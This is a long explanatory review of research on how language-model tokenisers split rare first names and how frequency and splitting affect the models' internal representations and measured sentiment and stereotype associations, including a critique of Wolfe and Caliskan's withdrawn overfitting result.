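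A better explanation may be that Florida voter counts are a particularly poor measure of how often people write these names. A name shared by 100 people in Florida may belong to millions in India or China, and training text comes from around the world. Some short Asian names are also surnames or match pieces of unrelated words. In Wolfe and Caliskan's Wikipedia counts, the median Asian female name occurred almost as often as the median White female name.

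This explanation is incomplete on its own, because many Hispanic names are also common abroad. Florida has a large Hispanic population and a fairly small Asian one, so the voter count understates the worldwide use of Asian names more than that of Hispanic names. The "Asian/Pacific Islander" category also combines names from unrelated languages, such as Vietnamese and Hindi, and its average may hide large differences between them.

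### Names outside the United States

Comparable figures for other countries are hard to find. The closest come from *Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how 11 models handle Chinese names. Mainland China uses Simplified characters, while Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use Traditional ones, and many characters differ between the two. The researchers collected 152 popular full names from the mainland and 200 from Taiwan, all three characters long. They converted each list into the other script, character by character, and ran both versions through the models' tokenisers.

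For most of the models, the same name took a significantly different number of tokens in the two scripts, usually more in Traditional. If the tokeniser falls back on bytes, even a three-character name can become a long sequence. These were among the most popular names in each place, so even a very common name can take extra tokens because of the script it is written in. The comparison also holds the name fixed, unlike a comparison of Emily with Lakisha. However, it does not separate the effect of splitting from that of rarity, because the models may have seen much more text in one script than in the other.

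Country names offer a parallel in which the link between text and status is easier to measure. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) found that BERT's vocabulary contains 134 of the 159 single-word names of United Nations members. Single-token names occurred about 75,000 times on average in an estimate of BERT's training text, compared with about 8,700 times for names that take three tokens, such as *Grenada*. Frequency explained 38% of the variation in the number of tokens, which probably underestimates its role because names like *United States* always take at least two tokens, however common they are. A country's frequency in the text also correlated strongly with its gross domestic product (Pearson's r = .82). How much a country is written about depends partly on its wealth, and the tokeniser's vocabulary reflects this even though it contains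 no information about wealth.

Names kept as a single token can also be at a disadvantage. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) tested how well models recognise named entities, such as people and places, in Arabic text and answer questions about them. The models did worse on single-token entities than on those split into several tokens, especially when the single token was also an ordinary word. Arabic has no capital letters to distinguish a name from a word with the same spelling, so the model receives the same token for both and has to rely on context. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worse on single-token entities than models with medium-sized ones, probably because more of these ambiguous strings become single tokens in a larger vocabulary.

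## What happens to a split name inside the model

A model that receives *Emilee* as *Emi* and *lee* has to combine the vectors for the two tokens into something that works like the single vector for *Emily*. Current models usually do this within a few layers for words that are common in their training data. There is much less evidence on rare first names, and Wolfe has withdrawn a central part of the best-known result about them.

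### Meaning carried in from other words

Garí Soler and colleagues note that a piece has one embedding for all the words it can be part of. These words may have nothing in common. For example, *patrolling* can be split into the tokens *pat* and *rolling*. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) that nobody could predict the word's meaning from these tokens.

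Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021), in *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, tested whether misleading pieces make BERT's predictions worse. BERT's tokeniser splits *superbizarre* after *superb*, so a negative word starts with a very positive token. They collected about 420,000 words with prefixes or suffixes from Amazon reviews, scientific papers and Reddit, and labelled each word by the texts it occurred in. They then trained BERT to predict the label from the word alone. One version used BERT's normal splits, and the other used the same vocabulary but split words where a prefix or suffix begins or ends.

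| Source of the words | Labels | Normal splits | Splits at prefixes and suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | negative or positive | .624 | .639 |
| Scientific papers | physics or computer science | .700 | .723 |
| Reddit | entertainment or discussion | .664 | .701 |

The scores are F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, averaged over 20 training runs. The gains are small, but the tasks are hard enough that people labelled only 71% to 78% of a sample correctly. For some words the difference was much larger. BERT's tokeniser splits *overseasoned* into *overseas* and *##oned*, and the model then gave the correct label, negative, an average probability of 22%. When the word was split into *over* and *seasoned* instead, the probability was 96%.

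The damage was limited to words of low or medium frequency. For words that occurred more than 500 times, the normal splits worked about as well or better. Hofmann and colleagues argue that a model can learn the meaning of a frequent word as a whole, but has to compute a meaning from the pieces when it has hardly seen the word. For example, BERT's tokeniser splits *mobilize* into *mob*, *##ili* and *##ze*. These pieces don't help the model work out the meaning, but the word occurs 6,904 times in the English Wikipedia, so the model can learn what the whole sequence means.

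If names behave like these words, splitting and rarity partly overlap as explanations. A bad split would do little harm to a name the model has seen thousands of times, and more to one it has seen three times.

Unlike these words, most names have no correct split. *Emilee* has no prefix or stem that a better tokeniser could preserve. There is no obvious reason why meanings from unrelated words should be worse for one group's names than for another's, unless the pieces themselves are associated with a group. For example, if a tokeniser split both *Latisha* and *Keisha* before *isha*, a model could apply what it had learned about one name to the other. Splitting would then let social associations spread to names that the model has rarely seen. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not include names.

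### How the layers combine the pieces

Researchers call the combining of pieces *detokenisation*. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) trace the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*. Kamoda's group looked for the process in a model's parameters, without running the model on any text. Most other researchers run the model and examine the vectors each layer outputs.

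In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on words from Wikipedia that its tokeniser splits. They gave the model each word with the text before it, took the vector of the word's last piece, and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. The new prompt contained none of the word's letters, so the model could repeat the word only if this vector identified it. The model repeated 64% of the words correctly with vectors from the fifth to seventh layers. It repeated 77.4% correctly with a vector from at least one layer, and Llama 3 did better.

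Each layer has two parts that help combine the pieces of a split word. Attention moves information from the earlier pieces to the last one. In the early layers, attention from the last piece of a word to the piece before it is much stronger than attention from a single-token word to the previous word. The feed-forward network then processes the vector at each position separately. When Kaplan and colleagues switched off the few feed-forward updates that contained the whole word (about 5% of the layers), the share of words they could identify from the last piece fell from 85% to 18%. Switching off the same number of random updates made almost no difference.

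The same study also ran a small test of splitting on its own, asking the model for the capitals of countries whose names are normally single tokens. The model answered 95% correctly with the normal tokens and 88% when each name was forced into two pieces. The countries and the model's knowledge of them stayed the same, so the split must have caused the drop. But the model had rarely or never seen these splits in training, whereas it has always received a name like *Emilee* in pieces, so the loss for such a name could be smaller.

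Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, also split words that are normally single tokens and compared the resulting vector with the whole word's vector near the end of the model. The cosine similarity between the two varied widely, even for very similar splits. When cut after *fo*, *folder* reached .94, but *food* reached only .51. In the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction for the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. When the researchers split *advanced* into *advance* and *d*, the model continued with *raft*, apparently because it treated the *d* as the beginning of a new word.

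To find out where the combining happens, the researchers copied one component's output from a successful split into a failed one. For example, *poor* and *error* can both be split so that they end in the piece *or*, but the model combined *po* with *or* well and failed to do so with *err* and *or*. When they copied the output of Llama 2's second attention layer from the first word to the second, the model's final vector moved about halfway towards the one for *poor*. When two words shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output did almost nothing, while copying the feed-forward output closed about half of the gap. So attention passes on which piece came before, and the feed-forward network combines this with the last piece.

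All twelve models in the study followed this pattern, and most of the processing happened in the first 6% to 30% of the layers. Words split into more pieces needed surprisingly few extra layers. The third layer's output contained most of the information needed for words in two pieces, and the seventh layer's output contained most of it for words in six.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward step as retrieving a word from an "inner lexicon". Busigin and Pinter disagree that it is a simple look-up, because the result changed smoothly, with no threshold, when they turned the feed-forward output up or down. A look-up might find no entry for a rare name, while a smooth computation would always produce some vector, though its quality could vary. Rare names could be at a disadvantage under either account.

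Once the model has combined the pieces, it seems to drop information about them. Feucht and colleagues trained simple classifiers on internal vectors from two Llama models to recover a token and the tokens before it. In the early layers, the classifiers stayed fairly accurate for most tokens, but their accuracy fell sharply at the last piece of a split word or a well-known name. This suggests that a representation of the whole had replaced those of the pieces.

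None of these experiments tested rare names that the tokeniser splits. Feucht and colleagues studied only entities known to the model and mention the names of people who are not famous as an open question. Busigin and Pinter had to exclude every word that the tokeniser normally splits, including proper names, because such words have no whole-word vector for comparison. A side experiment by Kaplan and colleagues offers a hint. It used a classifier to distinguish real words from meaningless combinations of tokens, with up to 89% accuracy, but the real words misclassified as nonsense were often rare.

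Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) ran the closest test on names in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*. They trained a short prompt that made a model reproduce the full name of a person, place or organisation from the vector of the name's last token, using names from a standard dataset. The best models reproduced about 65% of the names exactly, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences, so models treat names as units and do not simply store whatever came before. A name's frequency in the Pile, a large public training text, mattered more than its number of tokens, although the two were correlated.

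Morand and colleagues also found that the last token's vector often does not contain the whole name. The success rate for reproducing the name rose to 93% when the original text was available, because the model could copy the name from it. A model reading a résumé can therefore spell an unusual name correctly even when its internal vector identifies the name poorly, but it may lack the other associations it would have with a name it knew well.

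### Self-similarity

Wolfe and Caliskan approached the question differently and measured how much a name's vector changes from one sentence to the next. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit that contained the name *Taylor* and replaced it with each of their 3,757 names in turn, so that "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week". Every name therefore appeared in exactly the same sentences. They then calculated its self-similarity at several layers:

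s(w) = 1/(n² − n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)

Here n is the number of sentences and wᵢ is the name's vector in sentence i. The formula averages the cosine similarity between the name's vectors over every pair of sentences. A name whose vector never changed would score 1. For split names, the researchers joined the vectors of the pieces end to end.

In all four models, rarer names had higher self-similarity. Spearman's ρ between frequency and self-similarity ranged from -.523 to -.763 across models and layers. Split names also had higher average self-similarity than single-token names at every layer reported. The table gives these averages for the layer of each model that best captured how pleasant people find ordinary words.

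| Model | ρ with frequency | Single-token names | Split names |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | -.693 | .772 | .840 |
| GPT-2 | -.633 | .736 | .826 |
| T5 | -.573 | .702 | .769 |
| XLNet | -.698 | .613 | .653 |

The averages are not comparable between models. Ethayarajh (2019) showed in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that the vectors of all words tend to crowd into a narrow cone, so even unrelated words have fairly high cosine similarity. In GPT-2's last layer, the vectors of two random words point in almost the same direction. Comparing names within a single layer is more informative, since the crowding affects all of them.

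Wolfe and Caliskan interpret high self-similarity as a sign that the model makes too little use of context for rare names. They think the model treats these names more generically, much as people tend to see members of unfamiliar groups as interchangeable. A word with several meanings clearly needs different vectors in different sentences, but there is no agreed amount by which the vector for a first name should change between "I saw Latisha last week" and another sentence about someone called Latisha. Self-similarity alone therefore does not show that a representation is bad.

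### The withdrawn evidence for overfitting

A model could make little use of context for a rare name, which would raise the name's self-similarity, for either of two reasons. It may have *overfitted* the name, learning too much from the few sentences containing it, so that it now pushes every new use towards them. Or it may have *underfitted* the name, learning so little that it leaves the name's vector close to where it started.

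To decide between them, Wolfe and Caliskan compared each name's vectors at later layers with its initial representation. If the vectors had moved far from the start but still hardly varied between sentences, that would suggest overfitting. If they had stayed close, it would suggest underfitting. The measure was linear centred kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of the name's vectors at two layers, with one row for each of the 1,000 sentences, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The study reported that rare names in BERT were less similar to their initial representations, with a ρ of up to .702 between frequency and similarity, and this was its evidence for overfitting.

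On 29 November 2022, Wolfe published an erratum. The code had transposed the tables before the calculation, so it treated the dimensions of the vectors as sentences. After correcting this, the researchers no longer found a statistically significant correlation between a name's frequency and its similarity across layers in any of the models.

The self-similarity results are still valid because they do not depend on this calculation. But without the comparison across layers, nothing in the study distinguishes overfitting from underfitting. The abstract still includes the .702 figure, and the title still includes the claim that rare names exhibit overfitting, so a reader who misses the separate one-page erratum will not know that this conclusion is no longer supported.

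The corrected result is not evidence for underfitting either. CKA compares how two sets of vectors vary over the same sentences, but a name's row in the embedding table is the same in every sentence. Apart from position information, which some models add at the start, the later layers have no variation to match, so CKA may be unsuited to the question.

### Pieces as constant context

The high self-similarity of split names has a simpler explanation than overfitting or underfitting. The tokens of a split name always appear together, so part of each token's context never changes. Wherever *Emilee* occurs, *lee* comes right after *Emi*, whereas everything around *Emily* changes with the sentence.

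Attention weights add up to one, so any weight that *lee* gives to *Emi* leaves less for the rest of the sentence. Kaplan and colleagues found that this weight is large in the early layers. Busigin and Pinter likewise estimate that attention in Llama 2's second layer has about eight times as much effect when it joins pieces of a word as when it connects two ordinary words.

A simplified calculation shows how this raises self-similarity. Suppose that a name's vector in sentence i is c + vᵢ, where c is the same in every sentence and vᵢ comes from the rest of the sentence. If the vᵢ all have the same length and are at right angles to c and to each other, the cosine similarity between any two sentences is

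|c|² / (|c|² + |v|²)

With |c|² = 3 and |v|² = 1, self-similarity is .75. If a constant neighbour raises |c|² to 5, self-similarity rises to .83, even though the model has learned nothing wrong about the name and still uses just as much information from the sentence. To explain BERT's difference between .772 and .840 this way, |c|² would have to be about 55% larger relative to |v|² for split names.

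This could also produce much of the correlation with frequency. BERT's tokeniser splits mainly rare names, so any effect of splitting on self-similarity will look like an effect of rarity. Rarity may still have its own effect, and comparing rare and common names within the single-token group would help to show how large it is.

Researchers could test this explanation. In GPT-2, the first piece of a name should be no more self-similar than a single-token name of the same frequency, because it receives no information from the later pieces. Wolfe and Caliskan reported only the combined vectors, which can't be used to check this. Using the same surname for *Emily* in all 1,000 sentences should also raise the name's self-similarity.

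### Split words of similar frequency

Some of the best evidence on this explanation comes from ordinary words. Garí Soler and colleagues tested whether vectors from BERT and similar models could be used to tell if a word had the same meaning in two sentences. They trained a classifier on pairs in which the word was a single token, using only the cosine similarity between its two vectors, and then applied it to split words. With BERT, the classifier got only 18 right out of 97 pairs in which a split word had different meanings. A split word's two vectors were so similar that the classifier nearly always labelled the meanings as the same.

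They also tested CharacterBERT, a version of BERT that builds one vector for each word from its letters instead of splitting it into pieces. On samples with equal numbers of same-meaning and different-meaning pairs, BERT's accuracy was 70% for whole words and 57% for split ones. CharacterBERT scored 67% and 66% on the same two groups, and its similarities were not inflated. If rarity had caused the inflation, CharacterBERT should have shown it too, since the words that BERT splits are also rare in CharacterBERT's training text. This fits the idea that splitting causes the inflation, but the two models' training data were not identical, so the comparison is imperfect.

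Part of the problem in BERT, then, is how to interpret the similarities. A similarity that is high for two whole words may be ordinary for two split words. The vectors of a split word could still contain the difference in meaning, and a classifier with a different threshold might detect it.

In the main experiment, the researchers took pairs of different nouns or verbs and checked whether the similarity of the models' vectors agreed with a score from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The WordNet score is only a rough substitute for human judgement. To control for frequency, they repeated the test with words that occur between about 180 and 5,600 times per billion. The table gives Spearman's ρ for BERT, where higher values mean better agreement.

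| Type of word | Neither word split | One word split | Both words split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns with one meaning | .52 | .47 | .44 |
| Verbs with one meaning | .53 | .39 | .42 |
| Nouns with several meanings | .39 | .45 | .41 |
| Verbs with several meanings | .46 | .39 | .39 |

BERT did worse on three of the four types when at least one of the words was split, but only the differences for nouns with one meaning were statistically significant. On nouns with several meanings, it did slightly better when a word was split. Results were not consistently worse for words split into many pieces than for words split into few, and BERT often did better on the words with many pieces.

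The control for frequency is also incomplete. Even within the narrower range, the whole words were about four times as frequent as the split ones on average, so rarity could explain some of the remaining difference. The study also left out proper nouns. A dictionary word like *saltshaker* has a meaning that its pieces can reveal or obscure, while a first name mostly indicates the person's likely sex, age and background.

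Nayeem and Rafiei come closer to the comparison needed here by testing matched pairs of first names in current models. They found internal differences in how strongly the models associated a name with ideas such as competence or trustworthiness, but this doesn't measure how well a model represents the name itself.

When Garí Soler and colleagues compared pairs of different words, the words that BERT splits were more similar to each other than those it keeps whole. This held in every model they tested, including CharacterBERT. Since CharacterBERT doesn't break words into pieces, splitting can't fully explain the similarity, and the words' rarity is an obvious candidate for another cause.

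### Country names

Zhou and colleagues studied rarity separately from splitting by comparing BERT's representations of the 134 country names that are single tokens in its vocabulary. The rarest tenth had an average cosine similarity of .610 with one another, compared with .582 for the most frequent tenth. Haiti had a similarity of at least .7 with 59 other countries, and France with 21.

All these names are single tokens, so splitting cannot explain why the rarer ones resemble each other more. The explanation might be that people write about the countries differently, for example about cooking in France and earthquakes in Haiti. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test with every country in identical sentences, and the pattern remained. But this only removes differences between the test sentences, and each country's vector still reflects what the model learned about it during training.

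The effect is also small. Frequency explained 8% of the variation in how similar a country is to the rest, and 9% in the identical sentences. Richer countries tended to be more distinct, but the correlation between gross domestic product and average similarity was only -.28.

Frequency mattered more when BERT had to fill in a missing country name in a Wikipedia sentence. It was right 42% of the time for frequent names and 26% for rare ones, again using only single-token names. When completing a sentence about the poorest country in the world, it predicted China, India and Brazil. A name can evidently have its own token and still be one the model rarely predicts.

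Zhou and colleagues then compared these countries with those whose names take several tokens, and the result depended on how they combined each split name's vectors into one. Split names were more similar to each other than single-token names were when they averaged the vectors (.668 against .628), but less similar when they used only the first token's vector (.589 against .625). Averaging cancels out some of what is particular to each token and keeps what most vectors have in common, so it can make split names look alike even if the model distinguishes them well.

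The same problem affects studies of first names. Wolfe and Caliskan joined the vectors of a name's pieces end to end to measure self-similarity, but averaged them to measure whether the name lies closer to pleasant or unpleasant words. The second measurement therefore uses BERT's own output for a single-token name, but for a split name it uses an average that BERT never computes.

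## Are rare names linked to negative sentiment?

The main evidence for a link is a correlation that Wolfe and Caliskan found in BERT. Among names that mostly belong to non-White people, rarer names tended to lie closer to unpleasant words, with a ρ of .492 between frequency and pleasantness. They also tested three other models and a second pair of word lists, and in those tests the link was weak, absent or reversed.

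### The association test

The method comes from psychology. In an implicit association test, people pair names with pleasant and unpleasant words, and researchers compare how quickly they do it. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan applied the idea to word embeddings, with cosine similarity in place of reaction time. Their test compares two groups of names, but there is also a version for a single name w. It uses a list A of pleasant words and a list B of unpleasant ones:

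score(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B) / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all words x in both lists

Suppose each list has only two words, and a name has cosine similarities of .30 and .26 with the pleasant words and .24 and .20 with the unpleasant ones. The means are .28 and .22, so the difference is .06. The sample standard deviation of the four numbers is .0416, so the score is .06/.0416, or about 1.44. A positive score means the name is closer to the pleasant words. The highest possible score is 1.73 with lists this short and 1.98 with 25 words in each list.

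Dividing by the standard deviation puts scores from different word lists on a common scale. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proved that the plain difference lacks such a scale. But after the division, the score no longer shows how large the differences are. If every cosine in the example were a tenth as big, the score would still be 1.44. It would also stay at 1.44 if every cosine were .10 higher, so a name's being unusually close to all words does not raise the score.

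The longer lists, reprinted in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), have 25 words each. The pleasant words include *love*, *honest*, *family*, *diploma* and *vacation*, and the unpleasant ones include *ugly*, *murder*, *cancer*, *divorce* and *jail*. Many of these words name topics as much as they express judgements. A name that appears often in crime reports could lie close to *murder* and *jail* even if most of the people with that name in those reports were detectives.

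To get the vectors, Wolfe and Caliskan put each name into the same neutral sentence, as in "This person's name is Latisha", and each pleasant or unpleasant word into another, as in "This is love". If the tokeniser split a name or word, they averaged the vectors of its pieces, because cosine similarity needs two vectors of the same length.

To choose a layer in each model, they scored ordinary words with the same test at every layer and kept the layer whose scores best matched people's ratings of how pleasant the words are. This was the ninth layer of BERT (Pearson's r = .881), the seventh of GPT-2 (.859), the twelfth of T5's encoder (.892) and the fifth of XLNet (.854). At these layers, the test captures the pleasantness of ordinary words about equally well, so if GPT-2 or T5 shows no link between rare names and negative sentiment, an insensitive test is probably not the reason.

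### The results for non-White names

The table gives Spearman's ρ between a name's corpus frequency and its score. A positive ρ means that more frequent names tend to be closer to the pleasant words.

| Words in each list | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | .492 | -.011 | .020 | -.139 |
| 8 | -.021 | -.022 | .229 | .020 |

Only one of the eight correlations is large. In BERT with the longer lists, the ranking by frequency accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranking by pleasantness (.492² = .24). With the shorter lists, the same names in BERT show no relation between the two rankings. In T5, the correlation is weak with the shorter lists and absent with the longer ones. In XLNet with the longer lists, more common names are slightly less pleasant. The researchers used the same frequency counts for XLNet as for BERT, so errors in the counts cannot easily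 explain why the two models' correlations have opposite signs.

It is safer to attribute the link between rare names and unpleasantness to something about BERT and these 50 words than to rarity alone. If rarity were enough to produce the link, it should appear in more than one model and persist with a different word list.

The p-value printed for the BERT result, 10⁻¹⁶⁷, doesn't match the paper's description of its data. The dataset contains 920 non-White names, and a correlation of .492 among 920 names gives a p-value of roughly 10⁻⁵⁷. A p-value of 10⁻¹⁶⁷ would require about 2,750 names. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the correlation at either p-value, but Wolfe and Caliskan may have calculated it on a different set of names from the one they describe.

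If they did use the 920 names, the result is weak evidence about Black names in particular, because only 69 of the names are Black and the other 851 are split almost evenly between Hispanic and Asian names. The correlation could also come partly from differences between these groups. For example, Asian men's names are much more frequent than Hispanic women's names in BERT's training text. If BERT placed the Asian men's names closer to the pleasant words for a reason other than frequency, frequency and pleasantness would rise together across the whole set even if they were unrelated within each group.

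Wolfe and Caliskan also did not publish the same correlation for White names. Without it, their numbers can't show whether the effect depends on race or only on rarity. If rare White names were just as unpleasant, the effect would be about rarity, and it would affect non-White people more only because their names are rarer in the text. If rare White names were no less pleasant than common ones, BERT would be treating rarity differently depending on the group.

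The correlation also cannot separate the effect of splitting from the effect of rarity, because BERT's tokeniser splits mainly rare names. The same was true of self-similarity. But the tokenisers of GPT-2, T5 and XLNet split rare names too, and with the longer lists, rarer names were at most slightly closer to the unpleasant words in those models. Splitting evidently does not, in general, move names closer to unpleasant words.

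Tests that compare Black and White names directly give different results for GPT-2. In *Mind Your Bias*, Husse and Spitz (2022) repeated several versions of the group test with 32 names in each group and 25 words in each list. Positive numbers in the table mean the White names were closer to the pleasant words.

| Sentences around the names | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral templates | .81 | 1.24 | -.21 | .25 |
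| Reddit comments | .20 | .25 | .21 | -.04 |

OPT and BLOOM are open models from 2022. GPT-2 has the largest racial gap in both rows, yet it showed no link between frequency and pleasantness among non-White names. A model can apparently associate Black names with unpleasant words without also associating rare names with them. The comparison is rough because Husse and Spitz used different names and took their vectors from GPT-2's last layer.

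Husse and Spitz mainly conclude that such scores depend heavily on small choices. An earlier study reported .02 for BERT on a version of this test that uses whole-sentence vectors, while Husse and Spitz got .68 with cleaned-up templates and a slightly different version of the model. Some other disagreements between studies came from a programming error that one group copied from another's code. A correlation that disappears when researchers change the word list fits this pattern.

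### Common women's names and gender stereotypes

Wolfe and Caliskan ran three more tests on women's names, replacing the pleasant and unpleasant words with words for career and family, mathematics and art, or science and art. A negative ρ means that more common names lie closer to the stereotypically female words, those for family or art.

| Test | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
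| Career against family | -.553 | .065 | .063 | -.333 |
| Mathematics against art | -.311 | .139 | .094 | -.199 |
| Science against art | -.304 | .244 | -.080 | .164 |

In BERT, the stereotype attaches to common names. This makes sense if the stereotype comes from what people write. A model needs many examples of a name to learn that it belongs to women, and only then can it associate the name with what the text says about women. A woman with a rare name would be partly protected because the model has not learned that her name belongs to women. Wolfe and Caliskan similarly conclude that including more names from a group will not help if the added text is biased.

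The pattern is slightly more robust than the one for race, because it appears in all three tests in BERT and two of three in XLNet. It is absent in T5 and weakly reversed in GPT-2. There are no matching figures for men's names. If common men's names were also closer to *family* than rare ones, a stereotype about women could not explain the pattern.

Together with the racial result, these numbers show that rarity is not always bad for a name. In BERT, rare names are associated with less pleasantness in one test but with less stereotyping in another.

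### Could the link be an artefact?

People use positive words more often than negative ones, and methods for making embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) pointed out that if both are true, a rare name will lie near unpleasant words even when nobody has written anything unpleasant about a person with that name. They cite Wolfe and Caliskan's correlation as consistent with this explanation.

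Their own data were 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained a separate model for each area using Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. They tested whether Black names were closer to unpleasant words than White names were, and compared the scores with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation. The second column below gives the correlations, and the third gives the standardised coefficients after controlling for how often Black names occurred in the area's tweets relative to White names.

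| Measure | No controls | Controlling for name frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | .23 | .06 |
| Explicit bias | .23 | .10 |
| Racial resentment | -.19 | -.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | -.23 | -.08 |
| Residential segregation | -.19 | -.12 |

None of the five correlations remained statistically significant after the control. Three had been odd even before it, because areas with more resentment, more opposition to affirmative action and more segregation had *less* anti-Black bias in their tweets according to the test. Name frequency could explain this, since Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, and the test then shows a strong bias whatever people there think.

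The study does not fully support the claim in its title that the associations work "only via name frequency". The coefficient for segregation fell only to -.12, and it was significant at that same value with a standard set of controls for income, education and population. A statistical control also cannot show *why* frequency matters. In places with few Black residents, there may also be real differences in what people write about Black people, for instance more about crime in the news and less about friends and colleagues.

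In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) ruled out real differences by moving every word in the English Wikipedia to a random position. Each word still occurred exactly as often as before, but its neighbours were meaningless, so a sound test should find no associations. They trained two older methods, Word2Vec and GloVe, on five scrambled copies and measured whether words lay closer to female words (*she*, *woman*, *daughter*) or male ones (*he*, *man*, *son*).

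Frequent words still scored as male, and with GloVe, rare words scored as female. The researchers suggest that this happens because the male and female words themselves differ in frequency, since *he* occurs 11.8 million times in their copy of Wikipedia and *she* only 3.5 million. They expect the same problem with any two word lists of unequal frequency.

In a related experiment, reported in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) deleted sentences containing *he* from a Wikipedia corpus until the word was much rarer than *she*. In GloVe, frequent words moved towards the more frequent pronoun, and rare words moved towards the rarer one. With *he* rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*. The pattern was similar for *african* against *european* and for *rich* against *poor*.

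If pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, this mechanism would make rare names look unpleasant. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) had already warned that the problem is easy to miss in tests of gender, where *man* and *woman* are about equally frequent, and that lists such as pleasant and unpleasant words lack this balance. Wolfe and Caliskan reply to that paper's criticisms by noting that each of their lists has at least eight words, but longer lists are not necessarily better balanced. They do not report how often their pleasant and unpleasant words occur. If the 25-word lists are less balanced than the 8-word ones, that alone might explain why BERT's correlation appears only with the longer lists.

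### Does the objection apply to BERT?

All of these experiments used methods that, unlike BERT, give each word a single vector. Frequency also distorts BERT's similarities, but differently. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, took pairs of sentences that share a word and compared the word's two vectors. The more frequent the word was in BERT's training text, the lower the similarity, even among pairs where the word had the same meaning. Frequency explained 13% of the variation in similarity in those pairs and 14% in pairs with different meanings. For the most frequent tenth of words, people judged the meanings to be the same in 54% of pairs, but a cut-off on cosine similarity classed only 25% as the same.

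Frequency had a weaker effect for pairs of different words, which are what the name test compares. It explained 6% of the variation, though the effect remained significant after the researchers accounted for how similar people found the words.

This distortion alone would not produce the correlation of .492. As in the worked example, if a common name's cosine similarity with every word were .05 lower, its score would not change, because the shift affects all the words equally. If the pleasant words, being more common, were .02 less similar to every name, the scores of rare and common names alike would fall, which would create no link with frequency. A spurious link would arise only if common names were especially similar to common words, and rare names to rare words. GloVe shows this pattern on scrambled text. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether BERT does, because their analysis used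 only the average frequency of the two words.

Wolfe and Caliskan cite *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021), which found that BERT's similarity scores can be too high or too low depending on how frequent the words are. But they did not control for this effect of frequency in their test of pleasantness.

Splitting could itself create an artefact, because some of the rarer words in the lists, such as *filth* or *caress*, may also take several tokens. The test would then compare two averages of token vectors, and averaging tends to make vectors alike. If BERT's tokeniser splits more of the unpleasant words than the pleasant ones, split names would move closer to the unpleasant words for a purely technical reason. Husse and Spitz found no apparent difference between averaging the tokens, taking only the first and taking only the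 last, which offers some reassurance. However, they compared whole groups of names and did not look at rare and common names separately.

GPT-2, T5 and XLNet do not show the link between rarity and unpleasantness when tested with the same 50 words. This is the best argument against treating the link as an artefact of how embeddings are made. If every method grouped words by frequency and so made rare names unpleasant, these models should show the link too. Their results also count against the idea that rarity itself makes names unpleasant, so BERT's correlation remains unexplained.

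A fairly simple experiment could settle whether BERT links rare names to negative sentiment. A researcher would replace the pleasant and unpleasant words with two lists of neutral words, such as kinds of furniture, each matching the list it replaces in word frequency and in how often its words are split. If rare names still lay closer to the list that replaced the unpleasant words, the original correlation would be at least partly spurious.

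### Famous names

Some of the names that draw the most negative text from language models are very frequent. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, had eight models continue sentence openings such as "Donald is a" and "Hillary is a", using the most common American first names and those of people often in the news. Each model wrote 50 continuations per name, and a separate program rated how negative they were. The table shows the average ratings for three politicians' names in the four sizes of GPT-2. An entry with "below" means the name was not among the model's ten most negative.

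| Model | Donald | Hillary | Bernie | Mean of all names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | .591 | .547 | .619 | .339 |
| GPT-2 medium | .629 | .522 | .565 | .350 |
| GPT-2 large | below .442 | .537 | .556 | .328 |
| GPT-2 XL | .546 | .490 | below .484 | .331 |

In the medium model, Donald had the most negative text of any name, 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. This is probably because the model learned the name mainly from text about Donald Trump, much of which was hostile or about conflict. Given only the word *Donald*, GPT-2 XL predicted *Trump* as the next word with 71% probability. The probability was 99% after "A new report from CNN says that Donald" and still 34% when the sentence introduced Donald as the writer's best friend.

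The training text clearly affected the results. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages, including a lot of news. Google trained Transformer-XL on Wikipedia, and none of the three names was among that model's ten most negative. The first GPT model, trained on fiction, wrote negative text about almost everyone, with an average of .687.

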